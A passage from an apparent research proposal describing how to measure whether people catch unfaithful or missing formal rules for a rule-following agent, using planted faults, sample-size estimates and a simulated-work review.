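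6. Assign each person at random to one way of reviewing: reading the rule in English, judging cases, or reading a computed summary. The share of unfaithful formulas that they catch is an estimate of d.

Planting faults is routine in software research. *MutDafny* (2025) compared 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs to find weak specifications, and Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that alters a program and checks whether it still passes. But planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the researchers should report results for the two separately. They should also count how often people reject faithful rules, because someone who rejects every rule would have a perfect d.

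The study would have to be large. If 190 of 200 rules were faithful, the estimate of p would be 0.95, give or take about 0.03. The chance that all the rules in an unreviewed set of 20 are faithful could then be anywhere from 19% to 67%. With 2,000 rules, the range would shrink to about 29% to 44%. The true uncertainty would be greater, because rules from the same person tend to share errors. To measure that, the researchers could count how often one person's rules fail together. They could also have two people who know the same business review each rule, to see which faults both miss.

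Missing rules need a different test. After people have approved their rules, an agent that obeys them could handle several weeks of simulated work, including unusual events such as a chargeback or a manager's illness. Each person would then review the agent's work and mark anything unacceptable it did that no rule forbade, and anything it should have done that no rule required. This would miss problems that never came up in the simulation, so the count of problems would be a minimum.
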